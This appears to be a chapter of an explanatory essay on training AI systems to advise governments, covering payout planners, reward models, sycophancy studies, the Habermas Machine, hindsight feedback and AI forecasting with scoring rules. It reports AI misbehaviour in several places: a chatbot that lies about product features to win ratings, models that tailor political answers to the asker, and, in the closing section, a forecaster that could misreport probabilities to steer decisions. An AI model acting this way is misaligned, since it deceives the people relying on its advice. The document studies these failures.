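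Unlike the planner in the investment game, this one had a memory, which made its decisions hard to explain. The 2024 preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitates it. The rule divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

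w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the number of units in the pool. At 150 units almost nothing is shared equally. At 190 units about a third is, and at 200 everything is. A rule like this lets the pool recover first and then readmits everyone who has dropped out.

In a test with new players, incomes under the simple rule were statistically indistinguishable from those under the trained planner, but more equally distributed. The researchers then retrained the planner on all the games they had collected. The new version produced more income than the simple rule, but again with more inequality. Players still rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more eager to play under it again. The simple rule may have been popular partly because the researchers had explained it to players in advance, at least in the first of these tests. They couldn't have explained the trained planner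 in the same way.

People earned the most money under the trained planner but liked the simple rule better, so a designer's choice between them would depend on whether the designer trains on income or approval. I expect most finance ministries would also prefer the simple rule, because officials can publish it, defend it in court and notice when it goes wrong. The trained planner would then be a source of ideas that people can check before adopting.

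### The designers' own objections

Most of the people who worked on these planners also helped write the 2025 review of the field by Tacchetti and colleagues, which openly discusses the approach's weaknesses. One weakness is that finding a good rule requires clones that behave like people living under a good rule, but researchers can't record such people until they have found one. If they clone players who have only known equal shares, the clones may have learned that contributing is pointless and may keep contributing little, even under a rule that would reward them for contributing more.

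HCMD-zero deals with this by improving the rule and the clones in turn. In the common-pool game, the clones correctly predicted how well the simple rule would do before anyone had played under it, which is another reason for optimism. Neither result helps much with real taxes. If each round stood for a tax year, seven cycles of two ten-round games would take 140 years. The early cycles could also do serious harm. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method suits only situations where unfinished rules can be tried safely, and suggest starting from a rule trained on simulated data.

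Clones can also miss a change that happens to a whole group at once. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people wanted while hardly anyone else had one, before demand jumped. Paying tax may work similarly, since many people pay partly because they believe others do. Clones trained on a country where nearly everyone pays would have no examples of what happens when that belief collapses.

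Strategic players are a harder problem, because people who know their behaviour will train a rule can try to influence that rule. Suppose the rich players in the investment game agreed to contribute nothing whenever a rule paid them less than they put in. Clones trained on those games would do the same, and the planner would learn to give the rich more. Players in the Democratic AI experiments had no reason to try this, because the researchers barred them from returning, so they would never play under the finished rule. Taxpayers, however, do live under the rules their behaviour helps to shape. Large companies, which are few and have good advisers, would find it easier to coordinate than millions of employees. The random dictatorship in the final vote doesn't prevent this, because players manipulate the rule through how they play.

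The planner may also let a majority exploit a minority, since it gains nothing from votes it doesn't need. In the investment game, the minority was the rich player, who could respond by keeping the coins, so a planner that took too much from this player lost the others' votes as well. People who depend on public services often have no such leverage. If a fifth player were too ill to earn any coins, the other four could vote to give that player nothing without shrinking the fund. The rule's penalty for free riders has a related flaw. In the game, everyone who contributed nothing did so by choice, but a benefits office has to distinguish people who won't work from people who can't.

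Koster and colleagues suggest changing the objective to protect minorities. A minimum payout for every player would probably work in the game, but someone would have to set the minimum, and a majority vote is a poor way to set it if the majority pays for it.

Finally, the players voted without discussing anything. They played ten rounds under each of two rules and then picked one. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they voted mostly for whichever rule they thought would pay them more. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. If the players had talked, a rich player might have accepted a lower payout after hearing how the poorer players were doing, and a poorer player might have learned why the fund was shrinking. Karten and colleagues included a little of what was missing in their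 simulated economy, where rival planners write campaign platforms and the workers vote each year on whether to replace the current planner. However, a language model plays both the candidates and the voters.

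## Training on human judgements of advice

The players in the Democratic AI experiments could judge a payout rule because they had just played ten rounds under it. A minister who asks a language model about pensions wants an answer this week, but it will be decades before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Engineers who want to improve such advice therefore have to train models on what people think of it when they read it.

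### Four ways to teach an adviser

Engineers could train a model to imitate people with good judgement, reward it for answers that experts rate highly, give it written principles, or have two models argue in front of a judge. Leong's prize-winning essay *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares the first three with a more modest method, in which the system only picks relevant sayings from a fixed list. Leong calls the essay's verdicts on these methods "hot-takes", but the reasons given for them are useful.

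Leong prefers training models to imitate individual advisers. Engineers would train a model on serious discussion and then make a separate copy for each adviser, using that person's writing and interviews. A finance ministry could have copies of a retired central banker, a trade unionist and an economist discuss a pension reform. The attraction is that people can check the result. The economist can read her copy's answer and object that she would never recommend that, even though nobody can quickly find out whether a pension plan is wise. For a dead adviser, engineers can keep some of the writings out of training and test whether the copy predicts them. Leong also expects people to trust such copies less, because the copies will disagree with each other.

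Someone still has to decide who counts as wise. Leong replies that every method involves such choices, and that naming the advisers at least makes the choices visible. This reply is more convincing for a private user than for a government, which could name its allies as advisers. Published speeches also leave out most of what made a central banker good at the job, including the options she rejected and why.

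Expert ratings are easier to collect, since this is ordinary RLHF with better-qualified raters. Leong considers the approach very feasible but very vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Training rewards whatever leads experts to call an answer wise, and a measured tone or a well-placed historical parallel may do that as reliably as good judgement. Experts would struggle to tell the difference, because wisdom usually becomes clear only across many situations over a long time. They may also interpret an answer differently from the person who uses it. An expert might approve "phase the reform in gradually" thinking it means over three years, while a minister takes it to mean waiting until after the next election.

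In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles. A language model compares answers against the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on a model's feedback gives results similar to RLHF. A government could publish its principles and let the opposition criticise them, which would be hard to do with ten thousand ratings. But a principle such as "treat future taxpayers fairly" leaves whoever applies it to decide most of what fairness requires. Leong thinks a full set of principles would be hard to write even in fifty years, and people would still have to rate how well the system followed them.

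In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters, who argued over questions about a story the judge hadn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser. Those questions had right answers, but in a debate over inheritance tax both sides could get every fact right, and the judge would then choose the winner based on their own values.

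### What a reward model learns from divided experts

Most of these methods need a reward model, which turns comparisons into scores. The formula from the first section, which gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, is known as the Bradley-Terry model. To fit it, engineers adjust the scores until the average of

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(s(w) − s(l)))]

over all comparisons is as small as possible, where w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the other one. This penalises the reward model heavily when it gives the losing answer a much higher score.

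Suppose 100 economists compare two answers, one for raising the minimum wage by 10% and one against. If 80 prefer the answer in favour, the best fit scores it ln(80/20), or about 1.39 points, above the other. If they split 50-50, the two answers score equally, as they would if none of the economists had a view.

Reinforcement learning then has to produce an answer anyway. With the usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour, the best the model can do is choose each answer with a probability proportional to

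p₀ × e^(s/λ)

where p₀ is the probability of that answer before this training and λ is the strength of the penalty. With equal scores, the balance between the two answers doesn't change. If the model favoured the rise 70 per cent of the time before the economists were asked, it still does. On the very question where the experts disagree most, its advice comes from whatever text it happened to learn from earlier.

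A tiny majority can have the opposite effect. If 52 of the 100 economists favour the rise, its lead is only 0.08 points. But with λ at 0.02, a model that began at 50-50 ends up recommending the rise 98 per cent of the time, so a minister who asked it repeatedly would conclude that the question was settled.

When experts disagree, style can also determine which answer the reward model favours. Suppose the economists split evenly on the minimum wage, but 60 per cent of them prefer whichever answer opens more confidently. The reward model then scores the more confident opening about 0.41 points higher and gives neither policy an advantage. Training on those scores makes the advice more confident without making it better informed, even though every economist rated honestly. Engineers could avoid some of this by training the system to predict how many experts would take each side and what reasons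 they would give, so that the minister at least learns that the experts disagree.

### Telling people what they want to hear

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how far sycophancy extends to politics. They gave six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from American opinion surveys and changed only what the asker said about themselves.

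When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions that most divided the parties. This share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. By the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, at least partly because the models had less room to move left.

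The models may not have treated the anonymous asker as neutral either. They nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic when asked who was probably putting the questions. When asked which answer that person wanted, 75 per cent of the time they chose the one that Democrats favour. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests of political bias partly measure sycophancy towards the tester.

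The study used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it writes a long memo about pensions. It also tested finished models, so it can't establish which stage of training caused the shifts. Still, a prime minister who wants a second opinion from a model would do well not to mention his party.

Some of the lean may come from the reward models. An earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They removed the political examples they found from the training data, but 11 of the 12 models still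 leaned left. On taxation, however, both kinds of reward model favoured the right-leaning statements.

Fulay and colleagues couldn't find the cause of the lean. A language model had written the political statements, and it may have argued one side's case better. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points to pretraining, when a model learns from ordinary text before anyone rates its answers. If that's right, recruiting a politically balanced panel of experts wouldn't fully remove the lean.

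### How developers test for even-handedness

AI companies now test for political bias themselves. Anthropic trains Claude on written character traits that include even-handedness, and in November 2025 it published a test that compares a model's responses to opposite requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that the law weakens it. Another model grades whether the two responses are equally detailed and helpful. According to Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66.

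The small differences at the top mean little, because the scores depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic also conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

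A sycophantic model could still score highly, because it would treat both sides equally if it wrote a superb case for whatever each asker already believed. Anthropic separately measures whether responses acknowledge opposing views, which helps, but neither measure shows whether the model would recommend a good policy. On some questions the evidence favours one side, and a minister needs to know that.

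### The Habermas Machine

An adviser could also try to find a position that the people affected would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a team that included several of the Democratic AI researchers trained a system to do this. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works with small groups, usually of five:

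1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A personalised reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the winners.
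5. The group members rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select new statements, and the group votes again.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. A later essay about the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts and says that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements people endorsed. The election uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and resolves cycles by the strength of the victories. This method deals with the problem of near-copies from the earlier example, where a slightly worse copy of Y let Y overtake X in a Borda count. Under the Schulze method, X wins because it beats both versions of Y by three votes to two.

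In all, 5,734 people in Britain took part in the experiments. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random to write its statement and paid that person a bonus each time the others preferred it. People preferred the system's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time.

This is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The machine's main advantage is probably its lower cost, since it writes a statement in seconds and doesn't have to be paid.

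The process also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change. But groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may have come from mediation in general.

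Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system simply sided with the majority. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements written after the criticisms. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often (in about 30 per cent of the divided discussions) than towards the minority (in 20 to 26 per cent).

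Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The assembly discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused the changes.

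Unlike a real citizens' assembly, this one didn't hear from experts first. The system can't check facts either, so if everyone in a group is wrong about reoffending, the group statement may be wrong too. A 15-point shift on prison numbers is large for people who had heard no evidence about the effects of releasing more inmates.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three papers from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the objective and the voting method each contain a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that such tools treat political conflict as a technical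 problem and weaken the organisations that normally represent people. An article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate, which the Habermas Machine largely leaves out because participants never talk to each other.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair, even if they still disagree. That's a reasonable defence, but statements like these are less useful for making a decision. For example, everyone might endorse a statement that young people deserve a voice and that voters need some maturity, but Parliament would still have to choose between a voting age of 16 and 18.

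This problem could get worse in larger groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that optimising for the endorsement of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to check a summary of 1,000 opinions for invented ones. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then across all the clusters. Residents could then inspect the statement at every level. But each level can drop a view that is rare at every table. For example, if 100 of the residents need step-free access to the town hall, each table would have only about one of them, and its statement might leave that need out.

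The essay also warns that the reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. This would effectively give them less of a vote, however fair the Schulze method is.

Adding participants also adds work. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save time, but a resident who isn't following the discussion is unlikely to notice when her representative misrepresents her views.

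The Habermas Machine therefore seems better suited to informing decisions than to making them. A minister could use an adviser trained this way to predict which compromise each side is likely to accept, but somebody else would have to work out whether the compromise would achieve anything.

### Showing raters the results first

Liang and colleagues address the gap between approval and results more directly. They start from the fact that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

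Suppose a rent freeze would leave a town 2 points worse off than doing nothing. One answer makes the freeze sound so good that the rater expects a gain of 5 points. Another describes the drawbacks accurately, and the rater decides to do nothing. If the rater scores each answer by the result they expect, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0, so training favours the misleading answer.

With hindsight feedback, the rater decides what to do based on the advice, then sees a simulator's prediction of the result before rating the answer. After the misleading answer, the rater chooses the freeze, sees a predicted loss of 2 points and rates the answer −2. The accurate answer still gets 0, so it now has the higher rating. The simulator is given the rater's decision but not the wording of the advice, so a misleading answer no longer gets a better rating.

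The team tested this on chatbots that advised customers on televisions, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer couldn't. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1, and one who bought the cheapest suitable product scored 1. During training, a language model played the customers and rated the advice.

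One chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Its simulated customers gave an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average score for what they bought was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the purchase score rose to 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned each of them at random to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways:

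| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same average rating until they learned what they had bought. This is worrying for expert ratings of policy advice, because experts usually don't learn how the advice turned out.

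The method depends only modestly on the simulator. The purchase score of 0.18 came from a simulator with 70 billion parameters. When the chatbot's own model, a tenth of that size, served as the simulator, the score fell to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

But a purchase is easy to simulate, because the simulator only has to reveal whether the television has the feature the customer wanted, which is already in the product list. To simulate a rent freeze, it would have to predict how many landlords will sell and how many builders will stop building. If it underestimates both, the system learns to recommend freezes and to argue that they work. Hindsight feedback removes the incentive to mislead the rater, but it can't correct a consistent error in the simulator.

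The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, as it covers more years, the rater's choices approach those of someone who could see every future result. Results after the simulation ends can carry up to γ^(N+1) of the total weight, where N is the number of future steps simulated. With γ at 0.9 and one step a year, a rater who sees this year and the next five can still miss 53 per cent of the weight. Seeing twenty years ahead reduces this to 11 per cent, but a twenty-year forecast of a housing market is much less likely to be right. For policy advice, hindsight feedback therefore looks most useful where the main effects appear within a year or two and the simulator has already predicted similar cases correctly.

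## Training on forecasts that come true or fail

Hindsight feedback is only as good as the simulator's guess about what a rent freeze would do. With a forecast, engineers can wait for the real result. If a system puts a 70 per cent chance on unemployment being above 5 per cent in June, the statistics office publishes the answer a few weeks later, and the system can't change it by writing confidently. This is the closest thing policy has to the unit tests whose absence ACCount noted as a problem. Forecasting also provides plenty of questions to train on. A country reforms its pensions perhaps once a decade, but a month of newspapers contains thousands of questions whose answers will be known by the end of the year.

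### Why honest probabilities earn the most

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the usual definition: a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

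(q − y)²

Here q is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a housing bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing. If she says so, she scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90 per cent, it's 0.25. Playing safe with 50 per cent also gives 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

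(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero only when q equals p. The second part doesn't depend on what she reports, but she can expect to reduce it by finding out more, for instance by asking members of parliament how they'll vote. A system whose reward is minus the Brier score therefore gains from both honesty and research. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast on successive dates, proves a general version of this result for strictly proper scores.

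Rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between the forecast q and the outcome y, a forecaster who believed an event was 70 per cent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and 0.30 for saying 100 per cent. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, common in training on mathematics, has a similar flaw, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the model was 51 or 99 per cent sure. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

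Proper scoring rules differ in how they score forecasts of rare events. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores −4.6 and one who gave it 0.01 per cent scores −9.2. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998. I'd use the logarithmic score for an adviser on wars and bank failures, where the difference between unlikely and nearly impossible matters a lot.

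The choice of score seems to matter less in ordinary training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several proper scores as rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions. All of them had better Brier scores than the original model and were better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20 per cent chance happened closer to 20 per cent of the time. The model trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score.

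### Training on questions with known answers

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (May 2025) was an early attempt to train a model on the outcomes of its forecasts. The model, which had 14 billion parameters, read a question about a future event, gave a probability and received minus the Brier score as its reward. When it gave no valid probability, a strict version of the training assigned the worst possible reward, −1. A softer version assigned −0.25, the same reward that a forecast of 50 per cent always earns.

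Other teams have the model answer each question several times and reinforce the attempts that score better than the rest. On any one question, this can reward bad reasoning. If the housing bill fails, an attempt that gave it a 10 per cent chance after misreading the bill beats a careful attempt that gave it 70 per cent. This luck averages out over thousands of different questions, but not if the model sees the same questions repeatedly. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can then drift towards 0 and 100 per cent, and suggests stopping training early. It puts the improvement in two early studies at 5 to 10 per cent, which would take a Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it, which would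 matter to a minister who reads the reasoning as well as the number.

Questions with many possible answers need a different reward. If the question is hard, such as who will be the next finance minister, a well-calibrated model gives every name a low probability, so its Brier reward is nearly the same whether its guess is right or wrong. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) added a bonus for right answers when training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so misreporting confidence still doesn't raise the expected reward. Accuracy rose and the Brier score stayed the same.

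### Keeping the answers out

As with simulations of past reforms, training and testing on past events only work if the model hasn't already read what happened. Even if it hasn't, its search tool may return an article updated after the event. In either case, the model would earn high rewards for remembering or looking up answers, which won't help it with next year's budget. The proof in *AlphaBet* assumes that no such leak exists.

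Engineers can reduce the problem by using only events from after the model's training text ends, and by limiting searches to a dated archive. The surest test uses events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) also trains a model on such events. The model forecasts open questions and is rewarded once the answers are known. Over eight days, its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. This training has to wait for events to happen, so questions that take years to settle are of little use.

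*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus distrusts claims, based on tests of past events, that AI systems match the best human forecasters, largely because information about the outcomes can leak into those tests. Live contests therefore provide the most useful comparisons.

### How well human experts forecast

Human experts set a low standard for political and economic forecasting. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by advising or commenting on politics and economics. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical formulas. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. The most accurate experts drew on many ideas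 and often doubted themselves, while those who explained everything by one big theory did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own speciality.

Some people are much better forecasters. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues identified the top 2 per cent or so of their volunteers as "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues later found that superforecasters were as reliable 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in their 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

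If engineers want the previous section's panels of expert raters to be able to tell whether a plan will work, a record of scored forecasts is a better qualification than a professional title.

### Where AI forecasters stand

*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4, in 2023, did not significantly beat a forecaster who answered 50 per cent to every question. In early results from ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public 0.121, where lower is better. The best models scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't.

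*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) claimed that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, though it called the test relatively easy. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reached a similar conclusion about several systems. The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, many of which concern one-off events. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from databases, such as those of economic statistics.

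However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

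Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can do well by copying it. Of 527 entrants, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying would not help a minister asking about an unpublished tax plan, because there is no market price for that question.

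Metaculus runs a more direct contest, between its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI entrants. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
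| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1, so the choice of system matters.

AI systems have also started to beat people in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both. A system from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring of 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company. On 5 September an AI won a seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup runs for only four months.

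This evidence makes it hard to argue that the best human forecasters are clearly ahead of AI on questions that resolve within months. Nobody knows how they compare on questions that take several years to resolve, because good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test. AI forecasts are cheaper and faster, though. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters takes up to a week and costs more than $10,000, while one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another AI forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

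### Predicting the results of experiments

A ministry usually wants to know what a policy would change, which is a different question from what will happen. Randomised experiments measure that effect, so their results can be used to grade an AI system's predictions of it.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues described 70 American survey experiments to GPT-4 and had it predict how people would respond under each condition. A typical experiment showed people different messages and then asked for their opinions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, out of a maximum of 1, though GPT-4 tended to exaggerate their size. It was no less accurate on studies that were unpublished when its training text ended, so memory can't explain the result. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) says that in many cases the model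 was more reliable than human experts.

Changes in behaviour are harder to study than changes in survey opinions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had models predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from leading economics research, and 78 per cent of the predictions were right. Accuracy was much lower on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which often come up in government. The overall figure may also overstate the models' ability. Published experiments are more likely than unpublished ones to have found an effect, so a model could do fairly well by always guessing that the treatment worked. The models may also have seen some of the papers in training.

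More training on experiments improves a model's predictions of how people will respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model predicted the spread of answers in studies it hadn't seen 26 per cent more closely than before training, and it beat the much larger GPT-4o by 13 per cent. An employment office could use such a model to choose which reminder letters to test. National stimulus packages haven't been tested in randomised experiments, so governments have to rely on ordinary forecasts for those.

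### How a correct forecast can mislead

Suppose that half of all years are recessions. Parliament passes a stimulus in 80 per cent of recessions and in 20 per cent of other years, and the stimulus always cuts unemployment by one percentage point. A hundred years would look like this:

| Year | Stimulus passes | Unemployment | No stimulus | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 40 years | 8% | 10 years | 9% |
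| No recession | 10 years | 4% | 40 years | 5% |
| All years | 50 years | 7.2% | 50 years | 5.8% |

Suppose a minister asks a well-trained forecaster what unemployment will be next year if a stimulus passes. The forecaster doesn't know whether a recession is coming, but a stimulus is more likely to pass if one is, so the right forecast is 7.2 per cent. If the stimulus doesn't pass, the right forecast is 5.8 per cent. The stimulus therefore seems to raise unemployment by 1.4 points, although it always lowers unemployment by one point.

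Both forecasts are honest and would score well under a proper scoring rule. They're conditional forecasts, which describe what we should expect if we learn that the stimulus passed. Its passage is a sign of recession, and the forecast rightly reflects that. The minister needs a causal forecast of what would happen if she made it pass, whatever the state of the economy. That would be 6 per cent with the stimulus (the average of 8 and 4) and 7 per cent without. The same confounding made the employment office's job programme look harmful, but here it affects a forecast about the future.

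If the forecaster knows that a recession has begun, the conditional forecasts are 8 per cent with the stimulus and 9 without, and the bias disappears. An AI system could therefore forecast separately for many combinations of circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many to ask of a human but only moderately expensive to run on a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works. The method also helps only if the circumstances listed include whatever led parliament to act.

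AI systems may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The same post reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found a significant gap about a year earlier. The institute now plans to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened, which they can't do with real events.

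### Forecasts that steer the decision

Another problem arises when a government acts on the forecasts and keeps training the system on the results. Suppose programme A has a 70 per cent chance of meeting its target, programme B has a 5 per cent chance, and a minister always picks the one with the higher forecast. If the system forecasts honestly, A goes ahead and the system's expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If it instead gives A a chance of 0 and B its true 5 per cent, B goes ahead and the expected score is under 0.05. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because A never runs. A system trained this way could learn to recommend programmes that are almost certain to fail, because their failure is easy to predict.

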